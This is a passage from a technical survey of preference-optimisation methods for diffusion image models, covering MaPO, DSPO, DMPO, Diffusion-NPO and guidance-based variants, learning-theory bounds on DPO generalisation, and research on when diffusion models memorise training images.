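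Pick-a-Pic contains pairs, so Li and colleagues converted it to labels on single images for Diffusion-KTO. They labelled an image desirable if it had won at least one comparison and undesirable otherwise, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. These labels don't reflect how good the opposing image was, so a mediocre image that beat a terrible one counts as desirable, and a good image that lost only to an excellent one counts as undesirable. During training, they drew a desirable image 80 percent of the time, which made each desirable image about twelve times as likely to be drawn as each undesirable one.

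### Removing the reference model

In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) introduce MaPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model. It responds to a problem they call reference mismatch. Diffusion-DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred image over the dispreferred one more than the reference model does, but the model can improve in this way and still give the dispreferred image a higher probability.

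Suppose people prefer pixel art to photographs, and the reference model gives a certain photograph a log-probability 100 higher than its pixel-art counterpart. If training reduces the gap to 90, the difference between the log ratios is 10. With a large enough β, the Diffusion-DPO loss for this pair is then close to zero, even though the model still gives the photograph a much higher probability. A smaller β would let the model move further from the reference, but Hong, Paul and colleagues argue in the published version of the paper (2026) that it often lowers image quality.

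The MaPO loss in the published version adds a comparison to SFT. With e_w and e_l for the model's own denoising errors on the two images, it is

e_w − (1/β) · log σ( φ(e_w) − φ(e_l) ), where φ(e) = [e / (exp(e) − 1)]^β

The score φ is close to 1 when the error is near zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Here β controls how quickly φ falls, not the penalty for leaving the reference model. Because φ is bounded, the model cannot keep increasing the difference between the scores by increasing the dispreferred image's error.

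This loss pulls the model towards preferred images more strongly than it pushes it away from dispreferred ones. For example, when β = 1 and the error on each image is 0.1, the gradient of the preferred image's error has a weight of about 1.24, and that of the dispreferred image's error about 0.24. In Diffusion-DPO, the two weights are equal.

The 2024 version of MaPO instead minimises e_w − β · log σ( T · [φ(e_w) − φ(e_l)] ), without the exponent in φ, and Hong and colleagues set β to 0.05 and T to 1000. With these values, the push away from the dispreferred image is nearly as strong as the pull towards the preferred one when their errors are equal. The push fades once the preferred image's score is a few thousandths higher, leaving mostly SFT. Results for "MaPO" may therefore come from losses that treat the dispreferred images quite differently.

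Removing the reference model also makes the comparison depend more on how easy each image is to denoise, for reasons unrelated to preference. A portrait against a plain wall will usually have a lower error than a crowded street, whichever one people prefer. Diffusion-DPO removes most of this difference by subtracting the reference model's error on each image. MaPO compares raw errors, so a pair can appear correctly ranked or badly misranked before the model has learned anything about which image people prefer.

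MaPO needs less memory because it loads only one network. It can also train without human comparisons. Hong and colleagues point out that any target image, such as a drawing in a desired style, can serve as the preferred image, with the model's own output for the same prompt as the dispreferred one. The model then learns to imitate the targets, so these comparisons contain no separate information about taste.

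### Matching a preferred score

Direct score preference optimisation (DSPO; Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, 2025) aims to make preference training resemble the model's original training. The score of a noised image is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its pixel values, and it points towards more probable images. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative of the score, so ordinary denoising training is a form of score matching.

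DSPO changes the score that the model should match. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) describes the method as treating human preference as an additional condition alongside the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the target is

∇ log p(xₜ | c) + ∇ log P(preferred | xₜ, c)

The first term comes from the preferred images, as in SFT. For the second, Zhu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry probability that the image beats its partner, with implicit rewards in place of the unknown scores. After they drop several weights that depend on the noise level, the loss on the preferred image becomes

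‖ ε̂ − ε − β · σ(−m) · (ε̂ − ε̂_ref) ‖²

The dispreferred image enters only through the margin m. Without the last term, this is SFT. That term makes the model overshoot. If a = β · σ(−m) stays fixed, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals

ε̂_ref + (ε − ε̂_ref) / (1 − a)

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with a scale of 1/(1 − a). At a = 0.5, the model should move twice as far from the reference prediction as it would under SFT. Pairs that the model ranks badly have a larger a, so the model overshoots more on them.

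The overshoot is tiny at the setting Zhu and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They use β = 0.001, so a cannot exceed 0.001 and the scale cannot exceed about 1.001. The additional term is also zero at the first step, when the model and the reference are the same. The loss as written is therefore almost identical to SFT on the preferred images, and good results with it would be weak evidence that the comparisons matter.

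The SDXL version is a different loss. Zhu and colleagues considered the training images worse than SDXL's own output, so they did not want to imitate them. They replaced the true noise ε with the reference model's prediction and simplified the result to

σ(−m)²

Like Diffusion-DPO, this version depends only on the margin, and it raises the error on the dispreferred image while lowering the error on the preferred one. Because the loss cannot exceed 1, its gradient shrinks for pairs the model ranks very badly as well as for pairs it ranks well. This version trains the model on comparisons, whereas the other version, which has the same derivation, mostly trains it to imitate preferred images.

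Zhu and colleagues also prove that DSPO has the same gradient as the reinforcement learning objective when the training images come from the model itself, the reference model replaces the data distribution, and the weights have particular values. Training on Pick-a-Pic does not meet the first condition, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the method.

### Reversing the direction of the divergence

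*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the function that Diffusion-DPO applies to the margin. The method, DMPO, keeps the pairs, the reference model and the four denoising errors. The paper's argument concerns two ways of measuring how far the model p is from the optimal model p*.

The forward KL divergence, KL(p* ‖ p), averages over images from p*. It is large when the model rarely produces something that p* often produces, so a model that cannot match p* exactly tends to spread out to cover everything p* produces, which is called mean-seeking behaviour. The reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p*), averages over the model's own images. It is large when the model produces something that p* rarely does, so such a model tends to concentrate on one group of good images, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. The reinforcement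 learning objective behind DPO contains the reverse divergence.

Li and colleagues prove that the path version of the Diffusion-DPO loss has the same gradient as the forward divergence between

p̂* ∝ p_ref · exp(r) and p̂ ∝ p^β · p_ref^(1−β)

where all the probabilities are for whole denoising paths. The result holds when the loss compares many samples at once instead of two, and when those samples come from the reference model. In practice, Diffusion-DPO uses pairs, mostly from other generators, and trains on an upper bound at single noise levels. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that Diffusion-DPO *approximately* minimises forward KL. A matching theorem links DMPO to the reinforcement learning objective under similar conditions, with the additional requirement that β = 1.

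For a pair, the DMPO loss is

σ(m) · log[ σ(m) / (1 − α) ] + σ(−m) · log[ σ(−m) / α ]

This is the reverse KL divergence from the model's probabilities for the two possible orders, σ(m) and σ(−m), to target probabilities of 1 − α and α. Li and colleagues use α = 0.01 for SD1.5 and SDXL, so the target probability for the labelled order is 99 percent.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

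σ(m) · σ(−m) · ( m − log[(1 − α)/α] )

The derivative is zero at m = log[(1 − α)/α], or about 4.6 when α = 0.01. Training widens the gap between the images below that margin and narrows it above. DMPO therefore has a stopping point, which Diffusion-DPO lacks for a pair with a single label. The derivative is also small when m is very negative, so DMPO corrects very badly ranked pairs only weakly, as Diffusion-KTO does with images that it scores very wrongly.

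DMPO both reverses the divergence and lowers the label's certainty from 100 to 99 percent. A forward divergence with the same 99 percent target would also have its minimum at a margin of 4.6. The direction matters only when the model cannot reach the target on every pair, because it then determines which errors training tolerates. With two images, the divergence compares distributions over their two possible orders, not over all images, so the argument about covering or selecting groups of images applies only indirectly.

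Li and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour with points on a plane. The preferred points form two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and the dispreferred points form a third. After training with Diffusion-DPO, the model's samples avoid the dispreferred cluster but spread out fairly evenly. After DMPO, they gather in the larger preferred cluster. Li and colleagues count this as better alignment, but the smaller cluster contains 40 percent of the preferred data. If the two preferred clusters represented the tastes of two groups of people, the model would neglect the smaller group.

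### Using dispreferred images during sampling

Several methods train separate networks and combine their predictions when generating an image. They build on classifier-free guidance.

Diffusion-NPO, from Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, starts from the observation that preference training usually ignores the unprompted prediction in guidance. The sampler moves away from this prediction, so Wang and colleagues want it to represent images that people dislike. They train a second model on the same data with the labels reversed. With Diffusion-DPO, this means swapping x_w and x_l. With a reward model whose scores R lie between 0 and 1, it means replacing R with 1 − R. Sampling then uses

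ε̃ = ε̂_neg(xₜ, t, ∅) + γ · [ε̂_pos(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂_neg(xₜ, t, ∅)]

where ε̂_pos comes from a model trained on the original preferences, or from the base model, and ε̂_neg from the negative model.

The two models cannot differ too much, because guidance amplifies their disagreements. If their predictions were independent noise with a variance of 1, a guidance scale of 7.5 would give a result with a variance of 98.5. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the weights of the networks:

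θ_neg = θ + a · η + b · δ, with a and b between 0 and 1

Here θ is the base model's weights, η is the change from ordinary preference training, and δ is the change from reversed training. Including η keeps the two predictions similar enough to subtract.

The mixture makes it harder to say what the negative model contributes. Suppose preference training raises both the prompted and the unprompted prediction at some pixel by 0.01. If the same weights produce both, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives a total change of 7.5 × 0.01 − 6.5 × 0.01 = 0.01. If the negative branch instead uses only 60 percent of η and no reversed training, its prediction rises by roughly 0.006, and the total change is 0.036, more than three times as large. Some of the benefit of Diffusion-NPO could come from this amplification rather than from anything new the negative model learned about bad images.

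Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) uses amplification openly. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, treat the preference-tuned model as the prompted prediction in guidance and its base model as the unprompted one:

ε̃ = ε̂_ref + w · (ε̂_DPO − ε̂_ref)

A weight of w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A weight above 1 pushes sampling past the fine-tuned model, in the direction that training moved it. To limit overfitting, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune for only a few iterations and then raise w to strengthen the effect.

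In theory, w has the same effect as a smaller β. At the optimum of the DPO objective, p_DPO / p_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising this ratio to the power w and multiplying by p_ref gives

p_ref · exp(w · r/β)

which is the optimum for β/w. In the earlier two-image example, sampling from the β = 1 model with w = 4 gives the same result as training with β = 0.25. The equivalence is only approximate in practice, because adding predictions at each noise level does not sample exactly from this product, and a lightly trained model is not at the optimum. PGD also amplifies whatever else the model picked up in training, including features that merely accompany preferred images.

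Contrastive PGD replaces the DPO loss with two runs of ordinary denoising training. One copy of the base model trains on the preferred images, which is SFT, and another trains on the dispreferred images. Sampling adds their difference to the base prediction:

ε̃ = ε̂_ref + w · (ε̂₊ − ε̂₋)

Neither training run needs pairs or a reference model, so a collection of good images and a separate collection of bad ones are enough. Neither run trains a network to increase its error on an image, which avoids the main source of instability in Diffusion-DPO.

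The subtraction also removes much of what SFT learns from the source of the images. If both sets are sharper than the base model's output, both copies learn sharpness and the difference largely cancels it, leaving what distinguishes the two sets. Under the assumption used for SFT above, an image that wins a fraction v of its comparisons has a density ratio of v/(1 − v) between the sets. For an image that wins 80 percent of the time, the ratio is 4, so guidance with w = 1 should multiply its relative probability by about 4, compared with 1.6 in the set SFT trains on. Contrastive PGD therefore uses the comparisons more directly than SFT, even though the loss is the same.

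Jiang and colleagues also justify the method as Diffusion-DPO with the sigmoid factor divided out, which is only partly correct. If log p₊ − log p₋ is the implicit reward, the full DPO gradient has four terms. Two train the positive model on preferred images and the negative model on dispreferred ones. The other two, which contrastive PGD omits, push the positive model away from dispreferred images and the negative model away from preferred ones. Omitting them probably makes training more stable, but neither model then learns from a direct comparison between preferred and dispreferred images.

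Combining networks adds computation to every sampling step. One way to avoid this is to use the contrast between their predictions as a training signal. In one version of this approach, Kim and colleagues train preferred and dispreferred models on labelled data, then train a single network on the two models' predictions. Another version uses no preference labels, and the base model makes both predictions, one from the original prompt and one from a degraded version of it. This version can teach the network to follow prompts more closely, but it provides no other information about human taste.

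### Data and cost compared

The last column of the table gives the number of network evaluations per sampling step, derived from the formulas. These numbers are based on two assumptions: every method also uses ordinary prompt guidance, which takes two evaluations, and PGD and contrastive PGD run each network both with and without the prompt.

| Method | Data needed | Reference model in training | Use of dispreferred images | Evaluations per step |
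|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Pairs | Yes | Raises their error relative to preferred images | 2 |
| SFT | Preferred images | No | None | 2 |
| Diffusion-KTO | Images labelled good or bad | Yes | Lowers their implicit reward, with little weight on extreme cases | 2 |
| MaPO | Pairs | No | Raises their error, within a bounded score | 2 |
| DSPO, SD1.5 version | Pairs | Yes | Adjusts the target for the preferred image | 2 |
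| DSPO, SDXL version | Pairs | Yes | Raises their relative error, within a bounded loss | 2 |
| DMPO | Pairs | Yes | Raises their relative error up to a target margin | 2 |
| Diffusion-NPO | Pairs or a reward model | Yes, when built on Diffusion-DPO | Trains a negative model to favour them | 2, with two networks in memory |
| PGD | Pairs | Yes, and again in sampling | As in Diffusion-DPO, then amplified | 4 |
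| Contrastive PGD | Separate good and bad sets | Only in sampling | Trains a second model to imitate them, then subtracts its prediction | 6 |

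## The statistical case for learning a general preference

Most of these methods fit one scoring rule to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A single network scores every pair, so training on one comparison also changes its scores for others. If people's choices reflect the same tastes across the dataset, a rule that predicts many of those choices should also predict choices outside the training data. Learning theory gives conditions under which this holds.

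### DPO as classification

Take a prompt c and two images x and x′ in random order. DPO predicts which one a person will choose from the difference between their implicit rewards:

f(c, x, x′) = s(c, x) − s(c, x′)

The predicted probability that x wins is σ(f), and the DPO loss is the logistic loss of that prediction. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe DPO as logistic regression. The generator's log ratios replace the usual weighted sum of features.

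Wills and colleagues use this to apply classification theory to DPO. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons that the sign of f predicts correctly, counting a tie as half. They average over all comparisons that the data source could produce, not only those in the training set. A positive f means that fine-tuning has raised the probability of x relative to x′, so this accuracy measures how often fine-tuning shifts the odds towards the image people prefer.

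Disagreement between people limits this accuracy. If a share q of people prefer x in a given pair, no predictor can be right about that pair more often than the larger of q and 1 − q. The limit P* is the average of this maximum over all pairs. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, P* is 70 percent.

For a single pair, the expected loss is lowest when σ(f) = q, which makes f equal to the log-odds log[q/(1 − q)]. The log-odds are positive when most people prefer x and negative when most prefer x′. A predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore also has the highest possible accuracy, a property called consistency. Most pairs have only one label, so the model has to infer q from similar pairs.

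Wills and colleagues present consistency as a standard property of the logistic loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a matching result for the generator. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the model being trained can represent the optimal generator, that generator minimises the DPO loss. However, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the agreement between the DPO optimum and the reward-maximising generator depends on an implicit condition, without which another generator can have a lower DPO loss.

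### From excess loss to accuracy

Trained models do not reach the minimum. Write L(f) for the average loss over all comparisons, L* for the lowest possible value, and P(f) for the accuracy. Wills and colleagues show that

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*)

The proof works pair by pair. The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true probability q and the prediction σ(f), and Pinsker's inequality makes this at least 2(q − σ(f))². The model loses accuracy only when q and σ(f) fall on opposite sides of one half, and then it loses at most 2|q − σ(f)|. Combining these two inequalities and averaging over pairs gives the bound.

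The guarantee is weak, because an excess loss of 0.02 allows accuracy to fall short by √2 · √0.02 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. A shortfall this large occurs, for example, if people prefer one image to the other by 60 to 40 on every pair and the model gives the less popular image a 50.1 percent chance. The excess loss is then about 0.02, and the accuracy is 40 percent instead of 60.

An untrained model, which gives every image a 50 percent chance of being preferred, has almost the same loss on these data as a perfect model. The bound guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only once the excess loss falls below 0.005, when training has closed three quarters of the gap between the two.

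### Three sources of excess loss

Wills and colleagues also bound the excess loss of a scoring network fitted to n independent comparisons. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess loss is at most the sum of the terms in this table.

| Source of error | Term in the bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot reproduce the best scores | C · (DW)^(−4h/d) | A deeper or wider network |
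| The data are finite | 8R + 2M · √(log(2/α) / 2n) | More comparisons |
| No scores can match the preferences | I / 24 | Neither |

C is a constant, D and W set the network's depth and width, d is the number of values that describe the prompt and image, and h, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the best scores vary. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely networks of this size could fit random labels. If scores must lie between −B and B, M is log(1 + e^(2B)). The triangle-curl, I, measures how badly the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. The bound applies to the network with the lowest training loss. If training stops short of that, the bound grows by the remaining optimisation error.

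The bound is too loose to give useful numbers for images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so even with h = 1, halving the network term would require multiplying DW by 2^768. For the data term, suppose scores lie between −2 and 2 and n is 900,000, roughly the size of Pick-a-Pic v2. At 95 percent confidence, the part of the term after 8R is about 0.0115, which alone allows an accuracy shortfall of 15 points. The bound also assumes that comparisons are independent, and those in Pick-a-Pic are not.

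The split is still informative, because it separates errors that more data or a larger network can reduce from one that they cannot.

### When no scores fit

Suppose people prefer image A to B 73 percent of the time (log-odds of 1), B to C 73 percent of the time (also 1), and A to C 62 percent of the time (0.5). The order is consistent, but no set of scores fits, because the log-odds for A over C would have to be 1 + 1 = 2.

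The log-odds around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Log-odds computed from any set of scores would add up to zero. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples of images for the same prompt.

The best available scores are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. They miss each of the three log-odds by 0.5, so the model predicts 62 percent for A over B and 73 percent for A over C, when the true figures are 73 and 62 percent. If each image in a comparison is an independent draw from these three, the triangle-curl is 0.5. The term I/24 then allows an excess loss of 0.021, close to the actual 0.018. The scores still put the images in the right order, so this misfit does not reduce accuracy.

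A cycle is more damaging. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 1, the best scores would all be equal, and accuracy on pairs of different images would be 50 percent, against a ceiling of 73 percent. Wills and colleagues prove that when scores and log-odds are bounded, any positive triangle-curl leaves some excess loss, however large the network is.

Pooling people with different tastes can create triangle-curl even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A is a vivid portrait with good hands, B is a dull one with good hands, and C is a dull one with bad hands. Half the people care only about colour and the other half only about hands, and each feature is worth 3 points to those who care about it. The pooled log-odds are 0.98 for A over B, 0.98 for B over C, and 3 for A over C, so the sum round the triangle is −1.05. Gölz, Haghtalab and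 Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, object that methods such as DPO assume a single preference model although users differ, so it is unclear whether these methods satisfy users even on average.

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the fitted scores also depend on which pairs people compared. If the data for the first triangle contained only A against B and B against C, the best scores would be 1, 0 and −1. The model would then predict that people prefer A to C 88 percent of the time, but the true figure is 62 percent. More generally, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for any preferences, but that this optimum depends on how the pairs were sampled.

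If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the generator is flexible enough, any pairs that cover and connect the same images lead to the same optimum. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) objects that DPO presupposes pairs from the model's own output, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains on Pick-a-Pic. This objection is too general, but it is stronger when no scores fit the preferences or when the dataset lacks the kinds of images the model produces.

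In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) drop the Bradley–Terry assumption because human preferences can be cyclic. Their method, Diff.-NPO (unrelated to Diffusion-NPO), trains a model against its previous version, aiming for a model that no other can beat on average. The target for each image is its average win rate against the current model's output, which is well defined even when preferences form a cycle. But a win rate is still one number per image, and the loss still passes the difference between two images' scores through a log-sigmoid. The method therefore changes what a score means but does not enable the model to represent a cycle. It also trains on new images generated by the model, which could explain some of its advantage over earlier methods.

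### Guarantees after a limited number of steps

Fine-tuning usually stops well before the training loss reaches its minimum. Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse DPO for language models after a finite number of gradient steps. They begin with how training on one pair changes the margin of another. If only the last layer of the network is trained and each answer is a single token, pair i raises the margin of pair j at a rate proportional to

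β² · σ(−mᵢ) · (overlap of their answers) · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the margin of pair i, and gᵢ is the network's internal representation of its prompt. The overlap is positive when the same answer is preferred to the same alternative in both pairs, zero when the pairs share no answers, and negative when the preferences are reversed. What the network learns from one prompt therefore transfers to a new one if it represents the two prompts similarly and the same answer is right for both.

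Without this kind of sharing, a model would have to learn each prompt separately. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the error of a DPO variant in that setting. Ignoring other factors, the bound is the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, divided by the number of comparisons. With 58,000 prompts and only ten possible images for each, the numerator would be 5.8 million, more than six times the 900,000 comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2.

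To turn the equation into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that preferences fall into clusters. Each of K values, such as risk aversion, has one cluster of statements that express it and another of statements that oppose it. The prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement. The representations form Gaussian clusters centred at b + cᵢ and b − cᵢ, where b is common to all statements. The cᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to b and to each other. Every cluster supplies Q training examples, and test statements come from the same clusters.

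These assumptions make the problem easy. They permit so little spread that a typical statement lies within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for one value are 2 apart.

Im and Li stop training while the loss is still within a constant factor of where it started. By then, every training margin lies between about 0.03 and 1.1, so the model ranks all the training pairs correctly but gives none of the right answers more than a 75 percent chance. The error rate on new pairs is then at most

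2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

With ten values, this falls below 5 percent at about 880 examples per cluster, and with a hundred values at about 995. The data needed per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of values.

The sample sizes should not be taken literally. In the simplified version of the theorem, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 minus a failure term. For ten values and 880 examples, that term is far greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The term does not drop below 1 until each cluster has at least about 160,000 examples. The more useful result is that the required sample size grows slowly with the number of values.

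Im and Li also tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, with a dataset of statements expressing different personas. The representations shared a large common component, and after subtracting it, the remainders were nearly orthogonal between personas, as the theory assumes. The more personas they trained on (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16), the more slowly margins grew on both training and test statements. This also happened when they trained the whole network, which the theorem does not cover. The experiments support the theory's account of how learning generalises among statements about the same value, but they did not test values absent from training.

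This analysis is manageable because a language model can be trained on the same "yes" and "no" under thousands of prompts, whereas each image pair usually contains two new pictures. For a diffusion model, the corresponding quantity is the inner product between the gradients of two pairs' margins. If it is usually positive for pairs that reflect the same taste, training on one such pair should usually raise the margins of the others. Im and Li's clusters guarantee this for their language models, but it is an open question whether image pairs have a similar structure.

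### Noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extend the approach to labels that flip at random with probability ε. They consider one question with two opposite answers, and prompts whose representations cluster around two directions on a sphere. For N examples, the error on correctly labelled new pairs stays close to zero as long as ε is below one half by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). When the clusters are less concentrated, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

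1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. By this formula, a dataset with 25 percent of its labels flipped needs four times as many examples as a clean one, and a dataset with 40 percent flipped needs 25 times as many. Flipped labels push the model in the opposite direction to correct ones, which reduces the net push by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = ½ nothing is left to learn from. Im and Li obtain similar results when close comparisons have noisier labels than clear ones, which is closer to how people choose.

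They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviours from the persona data, with between 0 and 50 percent of the labels flipped. Accuracy was more robust to noise for the behaviour whose two clusters were further apart in the model's representations (18.3 between their means, compared with 5.1 for the other). Separation also depends on the model. For the less separated behaviour, the distance was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned one, which was the most robust to noise.

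Although individual choices between images are hard to predict, a large dataset can make up for many careless ones, but only if the errors average out. If people tend to pick the more saturated image whatever the prompt, more data will teach the model to favour saturated images more strongly.

### Transfer to diffusion models

Kang and colleagues found that a released Diffusion-DPO model ranked held-out pairs at about chance level, so using a logistic loss does not guarantee good accuracy. The theory of Wills and colleagues assumes exact likelihood ratios, but Diffusion-DPO replaces them with denoising errors.

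Each Diffusion-DPO update still classifies a pair, using its margin at one noise level. But denoising errors restrict the scores the model can give. Write a for the trained model's noise prediction and b for the reference model's, both made from the same noised image. Expanding the squares gives

d = ‖ε − a‖² − ‖ε − b‖² = −2ε · (a − b) + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The predictions a and b depend on the noised image, the noise level and the prompt. Once these three inputs are fixed, the noise ε is a linear function of the clean image, and therefore so is the implicit reward.

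At low noise levels this hardly matters, because the noised image nearly identifies the clean one and the network can use a different linear function for each clean image. At the highest levels the network's input is almost pure noise, so it has to use nearly the same function for every clean image. That function can reward a brighter picture or more orange in the centre, but it cannot reward a fox for having the right number of legs wherever the fox stands. A larger network does not remove this limit, which adds a source of error at high noise levels that the bounds of Wills and colleagues do not include, because their scoring network takes the clean image as input.

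The denoising errors also come from a bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself. *DiPOD* (2026) notes that the two coincide for a perfectly trained diffusion model under idealised assumptions. Diffusion-DPO trains the model to become worse at denoising some images relative to others, so there is little reason to expect the model to stay near that ideal. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) also substitutes the bound for the likelihood to derive a limit on how far its method moves a model from the reference, and describes the result as useful intuition rather than an exact guarantee.

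Even with exact likelihoods, accurate ranking would not ensure good images. DPO turns scores into a generator by multiplying each image's reference probability by exp(s/β), where s is the image's score, and this can greatly amplify a rare mistake. Suppose every image should score 0, but the model gives a score of 2 to a kind of distorted image that makes up 0.1 percent of the reference model's output. With β = 0.25, those images become about 3,000 (e⁸) times more likely relative to the rest and make up 75 percent of the new output. With β = 1, they would make up only 0.7 percent. If the comparisons come from the reference model, only about 0.2 percent of pairs contain a distorted image, so the mistake lowers ranking accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

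*Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for diffusion models directly. Its method minimises the true DPO loss instead of the Diffusion-DPO surrogate. In each round, the researchers train a network on samples from the reference model to give an updated estimate of the log ratio between the new distribution and the reference. To generate an image, the sampler adds a correction to the reference model's prediction at every step.

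Kawata and colleagues prove that, for convex objectives, the gap between the loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds, apart from the error in fitting the networks. For non-convex objectives, they prove that successive distributions stop changing if that error is small enough. They also bound how far the generated images can depart from the target distribution, given the errors in the reference model and the correction, and the size of the sampling steps.

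They also compared the two losses on points in a plane. The reference model produced two equal clusters, and the preferred point in each pair was the one closer to the centre of the right-hand cluster.

| Model | Surrogate loss | True DPO loss | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.346 | 3.26 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50 iterations, no regularisation | 0.311 | 0.340 | 3.01 |
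| Diffusion-DPO, 200 iterations, regularised | 0.337 | 0.343 | 3.30 |
| Kawata and colleagues' method | – | 0.328 | 2.02 |

Every margin is zero at the start, so the surrogate also begins at 0.346. In the 50-iteration run, the surrogate fell by 0.035 and the true loss by only 0.006, so the surrogate ended below the true loss. Jensen's inequality alone would have kept it above, so the other approximations in Diffusion-DPO must have broken the bound. With regularisation, both losses fell slightly, but the points ended further from the target than the reference model's.

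This is a toy problem, and Kawata and colleagues' image experiments used small pictures of butterflies and head scans. Their theorems concern optimisation and sampling, and do not involve the number of human comparisons. The method requires a preference between any two images the reference model might generate. A rule such as "closer to the target" gives a preference for every pair, whereas a human dataset covers only the pairs that people have judged. No theorem appears to bound Diffusion-DPO's error on new pairs in terms of the number of human comparisons in its training data.

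## The case from how diffusion models learn and memorise

Ordinary diffusion training gives a second reason to expect generalisation. Large diffusion networks have enough parameters to reproduce their training images, and doing so would lower their loss, yet they usually produce new images. Research into why suggests that gradient descent learns what the training images have in common long before it learns individual images. If preference training works the same way and stops early enough, the model should learn general preferences without fitting particular pairs.

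### What a perfect denoiser would produce

On a finite set of images, the denoising loss has an exact minimiser, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write out. Given a noised image xₜ, its guess at the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images. The weight on training image u is proportional to

exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ) )

If two colour training images of 32 by 32 pixels typically differ by 0.5 at each colour value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and we add noise to one of them up to t = 500, the perfect denoiser gives the original about 10¹⁴ times as much weight as the other image. The denoiser identifies the training image while the input is still mostly noise, so a sampler that uses it can only end at a training image.

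Trained networks often behave differently. Gu and colleagues trained a standard diffusion model on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 10,000 generated images. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. When they used only 1,000 training images and trained for ten times as long as usual, more than 90 percent of the generated images were copies.

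### Good samples first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025) attribute the difference to the length of training. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality and the share that were copies.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces were in the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training face. With 1,000 faces, the model therefore produces good new images between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 faces, it does so until about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying should begin before quality levels off.

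Copying begins later with a larger dataset, but not only because the network sees each image less often. At a batch size of 512, copying at 300 steps per face means that each face has appeared about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. To test whether repetition explains the delay, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained on the entire dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had processed each image equally often. Copying still began later with more images, in proportion to their number.

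Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so the number of images needed to create a gap between them stayed about the same. With enough images, a network of a given size cannot represent the perfect denoiser, and it does not copy however long it trains.

Training loss and loss on held-out images diverged before the network produced copies of training images. A network can therefore start to overfit before any copies appear in its output.

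Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear relation in networks with about 500 million parameters and in diffusion models that generate text. They also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces. Early in training, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise. When they began to copy training images, their outputs diverged, each towards its own training set. Before that point, what they had learned could not have depended much on which faces each had seen. This is better evidence of generalisation than an absence of copies, because a network that had learned nothing would not copy either.

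A model can begin copying its training data before it has learned everything it could from them. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With a moderate amount of data, the model learned only the lowest levels before it began to copy, but with more data it learned the whole grammar first. A preference about composition or the meaning of a prompt might likewise take more data to learn than a preference for vivid colours.

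### Why individual images take longer to learn

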